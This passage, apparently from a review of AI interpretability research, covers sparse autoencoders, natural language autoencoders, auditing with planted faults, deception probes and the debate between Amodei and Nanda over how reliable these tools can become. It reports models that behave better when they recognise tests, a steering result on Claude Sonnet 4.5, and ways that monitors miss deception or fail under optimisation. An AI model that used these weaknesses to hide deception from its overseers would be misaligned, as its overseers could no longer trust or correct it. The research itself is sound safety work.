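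Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in real text, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%, and all four found mainly the most common directions. This could matter for safety, because a dangerous concept may be rare in the text used to train an SAE. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, not of SAEs themselves.

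Verbalizers have failed a comparable control. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is first trained on another model's guesses about what an activation contains. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B that replaced these guesses with implausible statements. The resulting NLA rebuilt activations almost as accurately as a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. An accurate reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that an explanation is true, as Šekrst and Geld had argued. The NLAs were somewhat resistant to milder changes, such as irrelevant statements among the guesses.

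### Trying the simple method first

A complicated tool may work and still reveal no more than a few good questions would. AuditBench, which compared auditing tools on 56 models with planted faults, is the clearest test of this. Tools that only prompted the models in varied ways did better than tools that read or changed the models' activations.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, recommends making such comparisons routine. It advises researchers to start with prompting, steering, probing or reading the chain of thought, and to design something new only if these fail. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misconduct on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from the idea of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The best steering direction came from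 a single pair of contrasting prompts rather than from SAEs, which researchers had spent years developing.

This example also shows when changing activations can be better than changing a prompt. Researchers could instead try to make the tests more realistic, but Google DeepMind expects this to become very difficult as models get better at recognising tests. However, a steered model might misbehave because the added direction disrupted it in some other way, which the team calls a core difficulty in such experiments.

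### When removing a feature changes little

To show that a reading matters to behaviour, researchers have to intervene, as in the swap of "spider" for "ant". The result may be less clear-cut than in that example. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". The model should answer "Mary", and on average it scored the right name 3.73 points above the wrong one.

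A sparse autoencoder found features that were strongly active for particular names. Removing one lowered the model's preference for the corresponding name by about 0.7 points, so the feature did contribute to the answer. But when Munigety removed fifteen such features at once, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts. The features that distinguished names most sharply tended to affect the answer less, so explaining the model's choice with the cleanest-looking features would often mean picking the less important ones.

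*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example of how different explanations can fit the same network. A network copies its input to two units, A and B, and answers "yes" if either is on. Deleting one unit alone changes nothing because the other still carries the input. A researcher could conclude that the network uses only A, only B, or both, and each explanation would reproduce the network's ordinary answers. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, since "only A" and "only B" are equally simple.

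The researcher can settle the question by switching A on while the input is off. The answer changes to "yes", which shows that A affects it, and the same experiment works for B. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which changes will distinguish between the possible explanations, so even a successful ablation doesn't show that the researcher has found the only route to the answer.

### Repeating a result

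Munigety also reworded the prompts. An attention component that earlier researchers had identified as important still restored 96% of the model's preference for the right name, compared with 102% on the original wording. The SAE features also stayed active, but removing them had much less effect than before. A monitor could therefore keep detecting a feature after it had largely stopped influencing the answer. These are one researcher's experiments on a very small model, so they show that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

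Results can also depend on a tool's random starting values or on the model studied. Korznikov and colleagues repeated part of their work with three sets of starting values, at a second layer of Gemma, and on Llama-3-8B. Repetition by another team is more informative because it can reveal mistakes that the original researchers would repeat. Cooney and colleagues, for example, found the problem with the threshold in Apollo Research's deception probe only when they tried to reproduce its results. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind successfully reproduced the core findings about the Jacobian lens.

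Readings can also become less reliable when someone optimises a model or its inputs against the monitor, so a monitor that works well on ordinary text may still fail in these cases.

### Predicting the result

A prediction made in advance is harder to get right by accident than an explanation fitted to known results, provided that some possible result would prove the prediction wrong. Munigety lists seven hypotheses before the results. One was that the most selective features would not necessarily have the most effect on the answer, and the experiments supported it. Another was that removing features would damage the answers, weaken them or do nothing, so almost any result would have fitted. A dated public record would also give readers more assurance that the hypotheses came first than listing them in the same paper as the results does.

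Google DeepMind's team predicted that detectors built from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features would beat ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team says it learned far more from such tests than from about six months of making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, because nobody knew how accurate the reconstructions needed to be.

In the contest to find a model's hidden objective, the auditors likewise had to commit to an answer before learning the truth. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from this standard, because the purpose of such work is to suggest explanations for others to test.

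### Anthropic's aim for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would provide a "brain scan" that could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models.

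Amodei mainly argues that watching a model's behaviour can't settle whether it is deceptive, because a deceptive model would behave well when watched. He compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it. If researchers could look inside the model, they might catch it planning to deceive, or find its vulnerabilities to jailbreaks systematically rather than one at a time. He considers the work urgent because very powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before interpretability tools are ready.

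In one exercise cited as evidence of progress, a team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. The strongest objection to this evidence is that a planted fault may be much easier to find than one that arises naturally.

Some headlines made the aim sound larger, but the articles under them gave the narrower goal. Two examples are Gülen's (2025) *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* and ITdaily's *Brain Scan for AI*, whose headline describes Amodei as aiming "to understand AI models by 2027". Detecting a problem requires much less than decoding a model. For example, a probe can detect a request for a cyberattack without showing how the model would respond.

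The aim is hard to check because the essay doesn't list the problems or give a detection rate that would count as reliable. The nearest evidence comes from models with known faults. By late 2026 it was mixed, and fell well short of showing that interpretability tools can reliably detect most problems. NLAs had helped automated auditors find a hidden objective, but activation tools added little in AuditBench, and the deception probes that Cooney and colleagues tested did poorly on lies that models had learned in training.

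Descriptions of newer tools can also overstate what they do. Anthropic introduced NLAs in May 2026 with the phrase "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which could suggest a complete and accurate transcript, but NLA explanations are incomplete and often wrong about details.

### Nanda's argument against relying on interpretability

Neel Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI, but by 2025 he had changed his mind. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him that year, summarised Nanda's view as that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

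Nanda described several limits of interpretability tools. Current tools miss things, and researchers have trouble measuring how much because they don't know what a model is really computing. Models seem to contain some clean structure along with many small, messy rules that may never have a tidy explanation. It is also very hard to prove that something is absent. A researcher who understood 99% of a model could still have missed the part responsible for deception, and nobody knows what percentage would be enough. A capable model might also learn to make its internal activity harder to read.

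Despite his conclusion about reliability, he does not think the research is useless. He thinks methods that monitor only behaviour have equally serious flaws, so developers should combine imperfect safeguards that fail in different ways. In the same interview, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and work.

The best reply is in Amodei's essay, where he argues that each advance in interpretability makes problems easier to diagnose, even if no tool is ever complete. Nanda would accept much of this, so they disagree mainly about how reliable the tools will become. Amodei expects them to be reliable within a decade, while Nanda expects important errors to remain unless there is a breakthrough. Nanda is uncertain about his forecast, partly because large numbers of AI systems doing research could find methods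 that people have not.

His later statements are consistent with this position. In 2026, he doubted that either the Jacobian lens or a readable label for every neuron would give a complete picture of a model.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out a research programme for Nanda's team based on a similar view. The team had been disappointed by progress towards its earlier goal of working out everything a network computes. SAEs still made significant errors when reconstructing activations, with no sign that the errors would disappear. Models can also compensate when researchers remove a component, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, such as agents using tools over long tasks.

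The team therefore judges its work by "proxy tasks", measurable problems on today's models that stand in for a future safety problem. One example is removing test awareness from Sonnet 4.5. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used this example to argue that researchers can make useful progress without fully understanding a model.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises the practice of keeping interpretability's tools while judging them by whether they improve a chosen measure. It considers this approach appealing but fundamentally flawed. Google DeepMind acknowledges part of the danger. A lie detector that recognised only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a test full of them but miss real deception. The team proposes to keep checking whether each task still reflects the original goal, and to replace it if it doesn't.

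*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* raises the further problem that a tool can succeed at a useful task for reasons unrelated to its explanation, just as the BERT probes could classify reviews without relying on anything BERT had learned in training. Practical tests therefore also need randomised controls and margins of error. These requirements are compatible with the new approach, and Google DeepMind's own advice to try simple methods first is already a control of this kind.

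The more ambitious research has continued. Google DeepMind says it can't rule out that such work will succeed with more time, and Cammarata tried to revive it in 2026 with claims about readable neurons. Barez and colleagues' November 2026 survey treats the two approaches as separate research directions with different trade-offs. It also says it is unclear whether current methods for studying a model's internals are suitable or sufficient for the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss.
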